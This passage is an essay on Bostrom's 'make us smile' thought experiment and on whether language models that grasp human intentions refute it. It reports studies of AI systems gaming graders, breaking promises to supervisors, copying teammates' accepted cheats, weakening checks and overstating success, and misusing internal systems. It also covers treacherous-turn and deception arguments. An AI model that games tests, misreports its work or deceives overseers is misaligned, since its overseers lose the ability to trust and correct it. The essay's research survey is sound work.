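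If the programmers shouted that this isn't what they meant, a machine trying to interpret their instruction would learn that it had misread the request, and stop. A machine whose goal is to satisfy a formula would understand the shout just as well, but it would learn that the programmers may try to switch it off. More intelligence wouldn't change either machine's goal. The critics are right that understanding would protect us from the smile disaster if the machine's final goal were to do what we meant, but Bostrom is right that being intelligent doesn't give a machine that goal.

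Shortly after giving his answer, Bostrom writes that having an AI do "what we meant" deserves further exploration, and he returns to the idea in chapter 13. There he considers telling an AI to take the nicest action it can. "Nice" can also mean polite or fastidious, so the AI would have to pick the sense the programmers intended and want to act on it. The word "nice" then adds almost nothing, because the AI is really following a further instruction, "Do What I Mean". Bostrom writes that if we knew how to program that instruction in a general and powerful way, we could use it as the whole goal.

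It is hard to say exactly what an instruction to do what we meant would require. Bostrom suggests it might help to define our meaning as what we would choose if we were smarter, had more time and knew more of the relevant facts. This brings him back to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want it to do under similar idealised conditions. People could want something quite different under those conditions from what a programmer had in mind while typing "make us smile", so even a machine designed to do what we meant would need to be told which of the two to follow.

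Bostrom also describes how an AI might acquire a concept as difficult as moral rightness. Its makers might give it at least the linguistic ability of a normal adult. It could then work out what people mean by "morally right" and look for actions that fit. For this to work, the AI's understanding of language has to help determine what it pursues, not develop after its final goal is fixed.

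## Do language models that grasp our intentions refute the example?

If you ask a large language model to make somebody smile, it will usually offer a joke. These models learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, and their developers then train them to answer requests in ways people approve of, without giving them a definition of a smile. They also learned to understand ordinary requests before any machine could take over the world, whereas Bostrom's programmers have to fix the goal while their machine is still too simple to understand it. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some critics concluded that the smile example describes a kind of AI nobody is building.

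### Written values and learned ones

One complaint was that *Superintelligence* mostly assumes that programmers will write a machine's values by hand. Human values are complicated, so the written version would contain mistakes, and a superintelligence would turn those mistakes into a catastrophe. Today's developers instead train their systems on data people have produced, and the systems pick up human values along with everything else in it.

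Other readers replied that the book also discusses value learning, in which an AI works out from evidence what people value. The critics had written "mostly" because they knew this. They thought Bostrom was imagining a machine that treats our values as unknown, estimates them and acts on the estimate. A language model, by contrast, gets whatever values it has largely by imitating people.

The critics have a point, since nearly all the goals in the smile series are written descriptions. The exception is the AI that maximises its reward signal. Bostrom expects such an AI to please the trainer who gives the rewards until it has a decisive strategic advantage. That case ends just as badly, even though no programmer has written down any values.

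The critics argued that training selects for ability and good behaviour at the same time. Training can adjust every connection in a neural network, so it would probably remove a secret plan to harm people, since the plan wouldn't help the network score well. Pessimists often say that well-behaved minds are a tiny fraction of all possible minds. The critics answered that networks able to write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction of all possible networks, and training finds them anyway.

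Opponents replied that training only selects for good behaviour in the situations it includes. Two networks could behave identically in training even if one would behave well anywhere and the other had learned what its trainers like to see. Nobody can yet reliably tell such networks apart by examining their internal workings. The critics accepted that everything depends on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and found the evidence from language models encouraging.

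### Asking the machine what is good

A different argument from 2023 concerned value specification. Its supporters claimed that GPT-4 would report, on request, whether an outcome was good or bad, about as reliably as an ordinary person. This went further than claiming that GPT-4 understood human values, since a machine could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or keep quiet. GPT-4 also generally did what people meant when that differed from what they said. If the supporters are right, programmers no longer have to describe a good outcome in code, because the code can query the model.

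Programmers could replace the count of smiles with a language model's verdict on each plan. A model with ordinary common sense would reject paralysis, motor stimulation and pleasure electrodes, and probably the grinning virus too, even if nobody had thought of them beforehand.

Researchers who shared Yudkowsky's outlook answered that they had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people, and that the hard part was always making it care about what people want. They admitted that they hadn't foreseen machines becoming so good with language so early, but didn't think this helped much. They argued that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe.

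The comparison with the phone call is unfair in one respect. A stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can read all the details and could be part of the system that makes the plan. But the system still has to act on the answer. The people who made the argument about GPT-4 accepted this, claiming to have made progress on saying what is good but leaving open how to make a machine pursue it.

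The defenders also doubted that the model's answers were good enough for a maximiser to use as its goal. Knowing to call an ambulance when your friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre is much easier than identifying something that would still be good after a superintelligence had pursued it to the extreme. Suppose that one plan in every million is terrible but gets top marks from the model. Someone who asks about ten plans will almost certainly not come across one. A machine that searches a billion plans for the highest mark will find about a thousand of these terrible plans, and whether it chooses one depends on how many good plans also get top marks.

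The other side asked for an example of a moral judgement that people can make and models won't soon be able to make. One defender predicted that a model trained only on writing from before 1991 would not come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. Hardly any people would come up with it either, so this would be an odd thing to hold against the model. The defender conceded this, and thought that ordinary people can't directly state goals fit for a superintelligence.

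So the argument about GPT-4 answers the smile example if the example is about wording, because programmers can now convey what they mean by "make us smile" without listing everything they don't mean. The argument doesn't solve the problem of the maximiser, which would treat the model's approval as another score to maximise.

### Would an over-literal machine get the job?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that nobody would give such a machine power. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has performed well on less important ones, so a system without common sense would fail long before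 it could do serious damage.

Bostrom's AI that aims to make its sponsor happy would pass such tests. At first it knows no better method than being good at its job, so it gives helpful answers and makes money. It has no hidden plan until it is intelligent enough to think of using electrodes. By then, its record of good work may have earned it the access it needs. A treacherous turn can therefore follow a long period of good behaviour that involved no deception.

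Narayanan and Kapoor discuss AI that deceives its developers, and call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for it and can examine a system's internals, and better AI also helps detect it. This is a reasonable answer to an AI that is hiding a plan, but the sponsor's AI has no plan early on, so inspecting it then would reveal nothing. Their better answer to that case is that they expect people to keep control of consequential decisions, with financial controls and safety regulations as further barriers. An AI that thought of electrodes would then still be unable to put them in anyone's head.

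Their essay also describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and other cautious institutions adopt AI slowly. It also shows that a system can pass its tests for the wrong reason and be put into use, although in this case people found the fault and could correct it.

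The events of 2026 fit badly with their prediction of "immediate shutdown and redesign". Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, surveys cases of reward hacking, scoring well in training or on a test in ways the designers did not intend. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so he is hardly neutral, but much of his evidence comes from other organisations. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had found that it cheated more often on one set of software tasks than any public model METR had tested on those tasks.

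Rogero also describes OpenAI models that misused one of the company's internal systems for more than two months during training. OpenAI found out in early July, when the system crashed. It removed the models' access and repaired the flaws, but continued training them. Within days the models were misusing the system again, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on tests. Developers had plenty of warning in these cases but decided that the systems were too useful to abandon, which we wouldn't expect from the example of the robot in the paperclip shop.

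Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on what happens after a system misbehaves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want many kinds of defence, "of which alignment is only one part", and think society's ability to withstand harm is the most neglected. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first trials. Taking over the world would presumably be an open-ended task, so this gap, while it lasts, is some protection against a machine like Bostrom's.

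### Imitators and optimisers

Peter Salib and a co-author question whether language models maximise anything. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that the classic arguments treat an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals. A system that learns by imitating people instead tends to pick up roughly human goals and human ways of reasoning. The classic arguments would also lead us to expect better reasoners to behave more like maximisers, but Salib and his co-author saw no sign of this. They found it hard to imagine a language model fetching paperclips for its user and then consuming the world to make sure it had counted them correctly.

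Salib and his co-author qualify their reassurance, because they think goals acquired by imitation may drift during the second phase of training that developers now give language models. In this phase, the model practises problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and training strengthens whatever reasoning leads to correct answers. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games, learned in a similar way and arrived at strategies that people found alien. Salib and his co-author add that even an AI with thoroughly human goals could be dangerous, because people are dangerous to one another when they compete for resources.

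Still, training a model to maximise a score doesn't necessarily give it the goal of maximising that score. It may only acquire habits that happened to score well. Rogero gives an example from OpenAI, which wanted one version of ChatGPT to have a nerdy personality. The automatic scorer tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the model learned to mention them. OpenAI used some of its answers to train later models, which then talked about goblins too. This was reward hacking, but the models could have learned the habit without knowing that a scorer existed, so it isn't evidence that they were maximising anything as Bostrom's machine does.

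### When the score and the intention differ

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they believe about their scorer. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points in its training and had received no safety training. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Since the copies were otherwise the same, a difference in behaviour would show that the model acted on what it believed the grader rewarded.

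The team then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. In an earlier version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on, which is the sort of drift Salib and his co-author feared.

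The late version often stated the choice in its written reasoning, and sometimes acknowledged that it was going against what its developers wanted. It understood their wishes well enough, so its behaviour fits Bostrom's claim that knowing what people meant is different from aiming at it.

It is less clear that the model had the grader's approval as its final goal. Højmark and colleagues measure how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but their measure can't distinguish approval as a final goal from approval as a means to something else. They also expect the tendency to vary with the situation, so a model might consider graders when it writes code and the user in an ordinary conversation, whereas Bostrom's machine pursues smiles in every situation. Because the versions of o3 had no safety training, we can't infer from the figures how often the model that OpenAI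 sold would break a promise.

A larger study of cheating used models that people can buy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. He reused Zhong and colleagues' impossible programming problems, each with one faulty test. He told every agent not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task properly.

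Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When they could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated if it contained a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated. All the agents were given the same rule, and in their written reasoning they often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to ignore it.

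A machine whose only goal was to pass the tests should have behaved differently in some of these experiments. In one, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's unlabeled cheat. When an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, the number fell to 18. The warning didn't change which code would pass, so a machine with that goal would have ignored it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway, even though their code was unlikely to be accepted. These agents look more like employees who learn what is allowed from the people around them. Vaid offers a second explanation, that the agents simply learned from the record a method that worked, and both may be true.

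The habit was also less durable than a final goal would be. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents who had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Bostrom's machine would protect its goal from being lost in this way.

The study is a narrow basis for any larger conclusion. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, most of the agents were copies of a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The worst result was code that passed when it should have failed. The study does not show that a model would seize power to get a better score. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also behaved as the sceptics would hope, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's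 accepted cheat.

Models also cheat outside experiments. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce examined records of real programming sessions and found that models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work at high rates. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. He also reports a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models wrote out a reason for their exploit in 72% of cases, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. Some of these models may have known that they were going against the user's wishes, but others may have convinced themselves that they weren't, which would mean that they understand people's intentions less reliably than they appear to in conversation.

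If understanding people better were enough to make models behave, more capable models should cheat less. Rogero collects conflicting results. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On the SpecBench benchmark, however, more capable models cheated less. How a company trains its models may therefore matter at least as much as how well those models understand us.
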